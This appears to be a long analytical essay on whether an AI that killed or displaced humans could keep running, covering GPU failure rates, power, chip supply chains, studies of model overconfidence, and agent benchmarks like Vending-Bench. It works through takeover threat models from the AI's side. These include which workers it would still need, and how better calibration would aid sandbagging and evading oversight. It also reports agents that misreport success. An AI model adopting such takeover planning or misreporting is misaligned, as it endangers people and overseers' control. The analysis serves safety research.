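An AI with a secure source of power would have much more time. Most AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), and the best-known public record of how often these fail comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed about 78 percent to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and GPU problems alone accounted for 58.7 percent. This gives a yearly rate of GPU problems per GPU of

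r = 0.587 × 419 × (365 / 54) / 16,000 ≈ 0.104.

If GPUs fail at a constant annual rate r and nobody repairs anything, the share still working after t years is e^(−rt). With r = 0.104, about 73 percent would still work after three years, assuming every GPU problem permanently destroyed one GPU and nothing else.

Meta's newer machines are interrupted less often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a fleet of about 32,000 GPUs, again with 78 percent due to hardware. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.9 if each server held eight GPUs, which is typical, so the rate has fallen by about two fifths. GPU memory is now the leading cause of interruptions, and faulty GPU computing has dropped from first to fourth.

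Some interrupted training jobs can resume on the same chips, however. *Leto* (2026) reports that engineers resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance by restarting on the same hardware, and that a separate study of 256 GPUs put the share at 73 percent. GPUs retired from data centers can also keep working. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 secondhand GPUs and ran it for a year. They had tested the GPUs beforehand and discarded the weak ones, and they kept 10 percent more than they needed as spares.

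Other estimates of hardware failure range from very optimistic to very pessimistic. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites survival data from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes the data scientist David Bader as saying that about 9 percent of GPUs fail each year. A more pessimistic source, *ReviveMoE* (2026), cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM.

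| Evidence and assumption | Yearly loss | Still working after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Titan's best-cooled GPUs, from Goedecke | – | over 95% |
| Meta's newer fleet in Salpekar and colleagues, if each hardware fault destroys one GPU | 8% | 78% |
| Bader's estimate | 9% | 75% |
| Llama 3, if each GPU problem destroys one GPU | 10% | 73% |
| IBM's monthly rates, if each fault is permanent | 22% to 46% | 16% to 48% |
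| Meta's newer fleet, if each hardware fault disables a server of eight GPUs | 48% | 14% |

The two rows for Meta's newer fleet use the same interruptions but differ in what happens after a fault. If the AI can shut off the broken part, it loses one GPU per fault, and 78 percent of the machines survive. If the part brings down the whole server and nobody repairs it, the AI loses eight, and 14 percent survive. IBM's figures raise a similar problem, since many of its failures look temporary in the statistics only because the vendor repaired them.

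Meta records both a hardware-swap rate and a failure rate, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). An AI estimating how long it could survive without technicians would need the swap rate far more than the widely quoted count of 419 interruptions.

AI already does part of the repair work. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that diagnoses faulty machines and has cut downtime by 18.3 percent for GPUs and 16.1 percent for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. *SIGMA* (2025) describes another platform, where engineers used automation to cut the average time to return a failed server to use from more than 55 hours to about 5. Repairs there still depended mainly on when the outside service company could work on the chips. Software can identify a bad part and route work around it, but replacing the part takes physical work.

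Some faults are also hard to find. Salpekar and colleagues investigated interruptions caused by numerical errors, including cases where a chip returned wrong results without reporting an error. Engineers traced 37 interruptions to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, the errors were in 32 consecutive numbers out of the model's 2 trillion. An AI could probably do these investigations itself, but the hardware it ran on might be corrupting its reasoning.

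How long cooling would last is harder to estimate. Cooling accounted for only 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list, but people were maintaining the pumps and fans throughout. An AI that took this as the natural failure rate would underestimate how often cooling fails without maintenance. In Titan, cold air entered at the bottom of each stack, and the GPUs at the top failed sooner. Chips slow down when they get hot and eventually shut off, so a single failed pump could stop many healthy GPUs at once.

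The network looks sturdier. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.051 percent of the switches connecting server racks at Alibaba have critical errors or crash each month. At that rate, fewer than 2 percent would fail in three years, though each failure can cut off a rack of working machines.

Published claims about GPU lifetimes more often understate them than overstate them, which would make an AI more cautious. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats a claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. Goedecke traced the claim to a post by an anonymous investor, who was quoting an anonymous Google employee from what looks like a paid interview. He counters it with Google's statement that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full load. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the company had never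 retired a server with A100 GPUs, which came out in 2020.

The three largest cloud companies assume a six-year life for chips in their accounts, according to theCUBE Research, but such figures reflect how long a chip is worth owning rather than how long it can run. Old supercomputer data might also make newer chips look more reliable than they are. *Leto* notes that memory errors the hardware cannot correct were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100 as on the older A100. Even so, the better evidence suggests that most GPUs would last many years with power and cooling.

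### Living off existing chips

An AI could therefore reply that it wouldn't need to make chips for a long time. After a takeover it could take people's computers, and it might need only a small fraction of them. At a constant loss of 10 percent a year, half the world's chips would still work after about six and a half years, and a tenth after about 22. Fewer would last that long in practice, because hardware eventually fails faster as it ages, but the AI could also repair machines with parts from broken ones if it had robots to fit them.

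Running a model also requires far less than training one. In ordinary large-scale training, one failed GPU stops all the others, and Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job with 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. An AI that only has to keep running can spread itself over many small groups of chips and continue when some of them fail. Cao and colleagues ran a model with 70 billion parameters, which is large but well behind the best models, on GPUs that now sell for about $60 each. Data centers retire millions of similar chips with every new generation. These older chips use much more energy for the same output, which would be a problem for an AI already short of electricity.

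This reply is convincing for the first few years. The AI could put off making chips, and AI Impacts doesn't give that enough weight in its essay, which emphasizes the chip supply chain. But the AI would eventually have to restart an industry that had stood idle, without the people who knew how to run it.

The chip industry depends heavily on single companies or places at many points. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that other companies design. Cotra and Lee discuss it as the bottleneck for AI chips, since even Google, which designs its own, relies on TSMC to make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and its engineers maintain those machines in customers' factories. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene stopped the mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply most of the very pure quartz the industry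 needs to make silicon. Production resumed within weeks, after crews restored power and reopened roads.

Chips are scarce even when nothing disrupts production. Memory chips ran short in 2026 as AI data centers bought them up, and Cao and colleagues describe high prices and long delays for GPUs. These shortages are good evidence that people find it hard to expand production, but weaker evidence that an AI would run out of chips. Most of the demand comes from people, so an AI that had killed them would have no competing customers.

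Tacit knowledge is a more serious obstacle. AI Impacts notes that other organizations have struggled to copy chip makers' expertise. In the *Asterisk* conversation, Collier says that American efforts to bring chip production home keep running into a shortage of people with the right training. Those efforts can still hire experienced engineers and ask them questions, which an AI could not do if it had lost the engineers.

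A chip factory could also look easier to run than it is. Lee suspects that most routine tasks inside one are already automated and that people are there mainly because machines break. An AI that counted tasks might see that a factory was 95 percent automated and conclude that it was nearly self-sufficient. But the remaining 5 percent would be repairs, and much of the knowledge they require was never written down. A model trained on text would have trouble even estimating how much of that knowledge it lacked. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and she may be right about chip factories. Collier asks whether anyone would have the same incentive for the thousands of less profitable products that the factories depend on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill that gap.

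### Why an error about power is worse

Suppose an AI overestimates every unattended operating time by half, so it expects power to last three days when it will last two, and chips to last nine years when they will last six. Chips fail one at a time, so it could count the failures and would have years to notice that mistake. It would have at most two days to notice the mistake about power, and perhaps no warning at all. In the blackout in Spain, voltages were within their normal range about a minute before the first big loss of generation.

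Still, a moderate error about the public grid would seldom cause the disaster by itself. If the grid would last two days without people and an AI overestimated that tenfold, it would even then expect to lose power in under three weeks. It would have to be wildly wrong about robots to think it could replace the world's power workers by then. An AI is more likely to believe wrongly that it has a power supply that doesn't need people. It might own a solar farm with batteries that had run for two years without an operator, and overlook the contractors who cleaned the panels and replaced the inverters. It could then expect the farm to supply power for decades when it would last only months.

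Cotra adds that AIs on their own might have to protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms, in which solar eruptions disturb the Earth's magnetic field and can damage power grids. A two-year trial would probably not include such a storm. It might not include a main transformer failure either, which would shut down a site with only one main transformer until someone delivered a replacement.

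### How many people it takes

Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, and she wants an actual count. She proposes a research project to find out how automated TSMC and power production are, and what people and robots each do at every stage. One of her questions is "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?" She would repeat the count over time. If her ten-year forecast of self-sufficiency is right, robots should take over noticeably more of the work within the next few years.

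The number of workers an AI needs determines which kinds of takeover are possible. An AI that needs tens of millions has to keep something like a normal society going. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few thousand, or a few hundred, it might get by with people it had coerced or who had chosen to help it. She asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough if they wore cameras and earpieces and the AI told them what to do. Lee thinks such an arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would still take tens of millions of people because the jobs are too scattered. He also argues that if a thousand people were enough, the AI could use robots instead of people, even if the robots broke down every week and had to be replaced.

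A simple count of workers in the supply chain could overstate or understate how many people an AI needs. Many of them serve human customers, and an AI could do without them. Others seem unimportant but do necessary work, like the two caterers in New York who fed the grid operators. The people who sustain the AI also need food, medicine and fuel from people whose jobs have nothing to do with data centers, so it is hard to separate the AI supply chain from the rest of the economy. Collier raised this difficulty with Cotra, who didn't claim to have a way of drawing the line.

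If researchers publish such a map, AI systems will be able to read it. An AI that would otherwise have underestimated its dependence on people might then hold back. A more patient AI could use the map to work out which workers it still needed and which jobs to automate first.

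## Whether AI models know what they can do

An AI with a complete map of the supply chain could still misjudge which of the jobs on it it could do. Nobody has asked a model whether it could survive without people and then checked the answer. But researchers have often asked models to predict whether they will succeed at a programming task, since a computer can check the result within minutes. Most models predicted success far more often than they achieved it.

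### Calibration and discrimination

A model can accurately predict how often it will succeed without being able to predict which tasks it will complete. Suppose three models try the same ten tasks, and each completes tasks 1 to 5 and fails tasks 6 to 10. Before starting, each model estimates its chance of success on every task.

| | Predictions for tasks 1–5 (completed) | Predictions for tasks 6–10 (failed) | Average | Overconfidence | AUROC |
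|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% for all five | 50% for all five | 50% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% for all five | 85% for all five | 90% | 40 points | 1 |
| Model C | 90% for four, 60% for one | 90% for three, 60% for two | 81% | 31 points | 0.6 |

Model A is perfectly *calibrated* because it predicts a 50% chance of success on every task and completes half of them. Model B is badly calibrated because its predicted success rate is 40 points higher than its actual one, a gap called *overconfidence*.

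*Discrimination* is a model's ability to tell the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. Researchers often measure it with a number called AUROC. They pair every completed task with every failed one and find the share of pairs in which the model gave the completed task the higher probability, counting a tie as half. Model A ties on all 25 pairs here and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Model B ranks all 25 correctly and scores 1. Model C gets 8 right and 3 wrong and ties on 14, so it scores (8 + 7) / 25 = 0.6.

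Overconfidence is easier to correct than poor discrimination. If Model B learned that its estimates were too high, it could attempt only the tasks it rated above 90% and succeed every time, whereas Model A could not use its estimates to pick out the tasks it would succeed at. But an AI that needed every essential job done would be safer with Model A's self-knowledge, because it would expect to fail at half the jobs and hold back. Model B would rank the jobs perfectly but still give itself at least an 85% chance on the ones it would fail. Most of the real models in the studies below look more like Model C.

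### A dollar won or lost

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks before trying them. They warned the models in the prompt that wrongly predicting success could lead to "a very costly mistake." In separate runs, each model attempted the tasks.

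Every model overestimated its success rate, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. More capable models generally did no better, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose. The more capable Claude models also seemed better at predicting which tasks they would complete, but most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

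The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model that can think before it answers might solve the task before predicting whether it would succeed. This made the test cleaner but less realistic, since an AI considering a takeover would presumably think first.

In a second experiment, each model played a software contractor and received nine job offers in a row. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result, and it could look back on all its earlier contracts. The researchers drew the jobs from 271 tasks that every model could do and 193 that none could, and used all 512 possible sequences of doable and impossible jobs. A model would therefore earn nothing on average if it accepted every offer or declined every offer,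 and 50 cents per offer if it accepted only the jobs it could do.

Some models learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more over time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions and kept earning close to nothing, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

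The successful models became more careful but not much better at judging which jobs they could do, and Sonnet 3.5 did not improve at this at all. After failing at half of the jobs in their records, all the models still put their average chance of success above one half.

Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the models' choices made sense given their own estimates. For each amount of money a model had won so far, they looked for the probability that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. The models kept to these cutoffs quite consistently. At the cutoff p, a rational contractor doesn't care whether it accepts, so

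p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the money won so far and u(w) is how much the contractor values having it. Set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, and suppose a model with no winnings has a cutoff of 75%. Then u(−1) = −3, which means that losing a dollar hurts it three times as much as winning a dollar helps. All the models valued more money over less, and all were averse to risk in this way.

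The models' choices were therefore roughly rational given their estimates, and their losses came from overestimating their chances of success. A model that puts its chance at 80% expects to gain 60 cents on average from a contract, so it has good reason to accept. If its real chance is 50%, it will gain nothing on average. An AI could reason just as sensibly about a takeover and still destroy itself, because caution doesn't help much if the AI underestimates the risk.

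The third experiment used 499 longer tasks, in which a model had to fix a reported problem in real software. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could each take up to 70 actions per task, such as running a command, and estimated their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to complete and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others, which suggests that turning off reasoning did not cause the overconfidence in the earlier experiments.

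### Before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. After a model attempted a task, other copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. Some copies saw only the task, some saw part of the attempt, and some saw the finished work. They could read the code but not run it.

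| Average predicted success | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the task alone | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| From the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| From the finished work, after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures when they saw the finished work, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one case where the code failed, a copy that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success because the solver would need a technical name it might not know. A copy that saw the finished code found the logic sound and gave 82%.

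Claude Opus 4.5 became underconfident late in its tasks, predicting a 17% success rate when the actual rate was 27%. Its confidence fell during 97% of tasks, and fell slightly further on those it completed than on those it failed, so the drop was not a sign that it recognized which tasks it would fail. When a copy of the model saw only the finished work, average confidence was back up to 61%. An AI's estimate of its own chances could therefore depend heavily on when it makes the estimate and what it is looking at.

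When the copies were asked to look for bugs first, their overconfidence fell by 13 to 15 points. In one task, the solver added a single line so that a library website would display a new kind of book identifier, but the fix failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. A reviewer that was looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would drop the identifier before it was displayed, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

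For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates about equally for good and bad work. A simple statistical correction based on known results made its estimates far more accurate than looking for bugs did. An AI that listed the ways it could die without people would probably become less confident, but perhaps not by enough, and it would have no known results to correct the remaining error with.

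A second opinion from another model may not help either. When the three models predicted success or failure from the task alone, they agreed on 87% of tasks but were right on only 13% of those. They probably agreed mostly on success, while most attempts failed. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. An AI that checked a takeover plan with other models might get the same wrong answer from all of them and take their agreement as confirmation.

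### Newer models

Models released since then are less uniformly overconfident. Some underrate themselves on some tasks, but the newest models still have trouble telling their good work from their bad work. The newer tests don't show a clean trend because none of them repeats the two studies above.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, then guess their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes guessing more than 90 points for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. This is weak evidence of progress, because Opus 5's average score was about 97%, which left it almost no room to overrate itself. On one program where Opus 5 and Sol both did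 badly, each guessed around 70%, but Opus 5 scored 7% and Sol scored 14.5%.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them correct, without knowing which model had written them. The reviewers judged 53% of the code correctly, hardly better than chance. The Claude models and three Chinese models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code, while the GPT models rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code. The test was harder than those in the earlier studies because, for every wrong program, the set also included a correct one for the same request, so a reviewer couldn't score well by recognizing difficult requests.

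The two 2026 studies found opposite biases in the same models. Opus 5 underrated its own programs but accepted most of the wrong code it reviewed. GPT-5.6 overrated its own programs but rejected a large share of the correct code it reviewed. A model's bias on one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to its bias on another, and an AI could not correct its estimate of how well it would run a power grid just by subtracting 20 points.

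Models also tend to overestimate how long their work will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three models to forecast their own working time on 222 tasks. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the actual medians were 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. People usually underestimate how long their work will take. If an AI also overestimated how long it would need to replace the human workers it depends on, it would wait longer than necessary.

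On long tasks, however, models expect to be far faster than people. In an extreme case from an earlier experiment, Fable 5 predicted that rebuilding a complex program would take it 8 hours and a skilled human 4,000. An AI that applied the same ratio to mining or chip making would expect to replace human workers far sooner than it could. The main exception was work that required operating a desktop computer, where the models rated people as better. They might also rate people as better at physical work, but the experiment didn't include any.

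Other evidence suggests that models' self-knowledge is improving. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether models can use their confidence to make good choices, instead of asking them to report it. Leading models released since early 2024 have been increasingly good at this on factual and reasoning questions.

Developers can also train self-knowledge directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an AI carries out chores through text commands. The model attempted each chore several times and stated its confidence at every step, and the training rewarded confidence that matched the outcome. Its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many chores as before. It learned to recognize from its first step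 which chores it would fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore, which the code reviewers also found hard.

### Forecasting world events

AI systems are much better at judging probabilities when the question is about the world rather than their own abilities. On September 5, 2026, an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had likely matched superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction.

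In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters effectively tied with a team of the ten best bots, leading by only 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so forecasting skill is far from universal among AI systems.

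Forecasting contests penalize predictions that are confident and wrong, so doing well in them requires good calibration. The results therefore weaken any claim that AI systems are overconfident by nature. They also suggest that an AI could forecast its own success as it would any other event, by looking up how often similar systems have succeeded. For example, a model that knew it had completed 27 of its last 100 software tasks would not predict a 61% success rate on the next 100.

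But an AI could not learn in the same way to forecast whether it would survive the death of every human, because there are no past cases to train on. Developers can train a forecasting system on past events by repeatedly giving it only the information available beforehand, comparing its forecast with what happened and adjusting the system. The cup's questions also resolved within about four months, and the Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at an AI forecasting company who thinks human judgment still has an advantage in forecasts that span years.

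Whether an AI could survive without people is also a conditional question, meaning one about what would follow if something else happened first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

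AI forecasters also rely on a method that would work poorly here. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in Telling the Future and written by someone who works with an AI forecasting company, explains that AI systems can support almost every part of a forecast with historical rates and detailed analysis. He has come to think this largely makes up for their lack of tacit knowledge about how things tend to go. He is probably right about elections and oil prices, but there are no historical rates for a world without people, so an AI would have to rely on the kind of judgment he considers its weakness.

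### From coding to survival

Coding is one of the easiest subjects in which a model can learn its limits, because tests quickly show whether a program works and the model can try thousands of tasks. If a model gives itself a 90% chance of success on each of ten tasks, it should expect about one failure, so four failures strongly suggest that it is overconfident. Most of the models in these studies were overconfident despite having trained on a great deal of code, and models are probably worse at judging their abilities in subjects they can't practice.

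*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in the kind of software companies use to manage stock and orders. The software raised an error when the agent misspelled a field name, but not when it broke a company policy or made a poor choice. The agent almost always reported success. In one case, it invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge, then wrote working code to put them there. The paper suggests that training on code teaches a model to assume it has done a task correctly if its code runs. An AI with the same habit might conclude that it could run a power plant because its commands had produced no errors.

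Outside feedback greatly helps models correct mistakes they haven't noticed. Cuadron and Gupta found that models fixed a third to a half of their undetected mistakes after being told only that verification had failed. Starting again without that message didn't help. Telling them once which test had failed worked about as well as three rounds of the less specific message. While people are alive, an AI constantly gets messages like these, such as a technician's report of a leaking pump or a supplier's warning that a part will be late. If it killed those people, it might not learn of a mistake until the power failed, when it could no longer correct anything.

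One good objection to this step from coding to survival is that an AI could practice parts of the job, for example by running a warehouse or a small power station with robots, which could correct some large errors. But people would still be helping, as in the example of the solar farm and its overlooked contractors. A simulation could remove the people, but its designers would have to put in their own guesses about what breaks without people. If the AI built the simulation itself, it would be testing its beliefs against those same beliefs.

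Missing feedback might instead make an AI more cautious. The models in the contract game were averse to risk, and a well-calibrated forecaster gives less extreme probabilities when it knows little. An AI that recognized that surviving without people was unlike anything it had done might refuse to trust any estimate. This is plausible, and it would be the best protection against an honest mistake, but it requires the AI to notice how little its experience applies. A model can fail to notice this even in a subject it has practiced, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it gave itself an average 99% chance of success on tasks of which it completed 22%.

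The coding studies therefore can't be used to estimate how likely an AI is to misjudge whether it would survive. They show that a very capable and roughly rational model can still misjudge its own success rate by 30 percentage points or more.

### The risk in better self-knowledge

If overconfidence could lead an AI to destroy itself along with its victims, better calibration seems an obvious remedy. Kaddour and colleagues call self-assessment a critical target for safety research. An AI that knew it could not keep the grid running would have a strong reason not to kill the people who do. An AI with good intentions would also benefit from better calibration, since it would know when to ask for help.

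But better self-knowledge would also help a misaligned AI. Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor self-knowledge currently limits the risk from several kinds of misaligned behavior, such as *sandbagging*, in which an AI deliberately does badly on a test to hide its abilities. Suppose an AI wants to score 50 out of 100 and believes it can answer every question. It tries on 50 questions and deliberately gets the rest wrong. If it can answer only 60% of the questions it tries, it will score about 30, and the unexpectedly low score may reveal the sandbagging. A well-calibrated AI would come much closer to 50.

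The same goes for any act where failure has serious consequences. A hacker whose attack fails may alert the defenders, so an AI that can predict which attacks will fail is more dangerous than one that tries them all. Barkan and colleagues make the same point about escaping human oversight and acquiring resources. In the contract game, some models earned more just by declining more offers. A misaligned AI that similarly passed up attempts it expected to fail would make fewer attempts, giving people fewer chances to catch it.

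Better calibration would therefore lead a misaligned AI to make fewer rash attempts and more patient ones. The delay helps people if they use it to find and correct misaligned systems, but it helps the AI if robots take over more of the supply chain in the meantime. Whether people benefit overall depends on which happens faster, so it makes little sense to keep AI systems ignorant of their limits as a safety measure or to rely on better calibration as one.

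Developers will probably improve calibration anyway, because customers want to know when they can trust an AI's work. Cuadron and Gupta ask developers to make checking a task as much a goal as doing it, and Hathidara shows that training on outcomes can help. But this training only works where there are outcomes to learn from. An AI can practice breaking into computers or evading a monitor thousands of times, but it can't practice surviving the loss of its human workforce. It might therefore learn to estimate accurately whether it could take power long before it can estimate whether it would survive afterward. Such an AI would be harder to stop than an overconfident one, and it could still lose power soon after taking it.

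## How AI agents fail on long plans

An AI that judged each task accurately could still misjudge a plan made of thousands of tasks. Surviving without people would take such a plan, with most steps depending on earlier ones. AI agents have become much better at long tasks, but in tests where they run businesses and research projects, they still often persist with plans that have stopped working.

### How small errors multiply

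Suppose a plan has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single uncorrected error makes the plan fail. If the errors are independent, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right will complete a 100-step plan about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts.

Real agents do better than this because they notice some of their errors and fix them. If an agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the plan succeeds with probability

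(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ.

With p at 99%, the chance of completing the plan is:

| Steps | No errors repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | almost zero | 0.005% | 37% |

An agent that repairs nine errors in ten can attempt a plan ten times as long as an agent that repairs none, with the same chance of success. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives an example of how much repair helps. About 15% of its research agent's actions produced an error. If every error had been fatal, the agent would have got through its first ten actions only one time in five. Yet it produced a valid result on the main part of its task in 12 of 15 runs.

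Those errors were easy to catch because the computer reported them. An error that produces no message is much more dangerous, since the agent bases later steps on it. Errors are also often related. An agent with a false belief about how pumps wear out would make the same mistake at every pump, and would probably miss it when checking its work.

### Steps that wait for other steps

Replacing human industry would take many steps because each part needs products from the others. A fab needs wafers, the furnaces that make the wafers need electricity, and the power plant needs electronics from a fab. A fault in any of them can delay the rest. The steps would also keep changing. Cotra expects that a growing AI population would have to find new raw materials as old sources ran out, and adapt to heat and pollution from its own factories.

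Long delays make it harder to recover from mistakes because they leave time for fewer attempts. A software test may show an error within seconds, but a chip spends months in the fab before anyone can tell whether it works. Suppose an AI's existing chips will last six years, each attempt to make new ones takes 18 months, and each attempt has a 30% chance of success. The AI has time for four attempts, and the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If each attempt takes three years, it has time for only two, and the chance that both fail is 49%.

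Cotra thinks AI agents still lag behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and that this is why they do worse on long, open-ended projects even when they beat experts at short tasks. In January 2026, she gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of something Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet do.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of running a vending machine business. The model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it can't pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may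 demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The scores below come from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The table rounds all but the last score to the nearest $100.

| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
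| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

The best score has risen by about $820 a month, but models still miss most of the possible profit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times what GPT-6 Astra made. Newer models don't always do better, since Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5.

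Some failures look like carelessness about suppliers. GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before agreeing on an order, then found the supplier had gone out of business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Andon Labs says models misremember prices all the time. The best models negotiate well or find cheaper suppliers, and they work at a steady rate all year.

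Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, ranked only 12th in a simulated year of running a vending machine, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognized the test and recalled details from the research paper about it. It suspected a setup when a supplier closed, and it took customer complaints for exam questions. It also ordered in quantities too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicion was partly right, because the designers did put dishonest and failing suppliers into the simulation. But an AI used to such tests might also dismiss a real parts shortage as a test, and so ignore good evidence that it depended on a fragile supply chain.

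### Real shops and real customers

Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the same job with real goods in Project Vend. In the first phase, in 2025, a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). It could find suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but its mistakes compounded and the shop lost money.

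The business did better in the second phase. *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) notes that the team introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. Having a second agent act as manager was not enough to keep a shop running well. In December 2025, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal had one Claude agent run a kiosk in the newspaper's office while another acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

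Even these shops relied on people to rescue them. Andon Labs writes in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team." In April 2026, an agent called Luna opened a shop in San Francisco with a budget of $100,000 and two human employees. It had chosen the stock and hired the staff but forgot to schedule anyone for the opening weekend, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna recovered by persuading one of the employees to come in at the last minute. The mistake was harmless, but Luna had overlooked human labor that its plan required, and it could recover only because an employee was still available.

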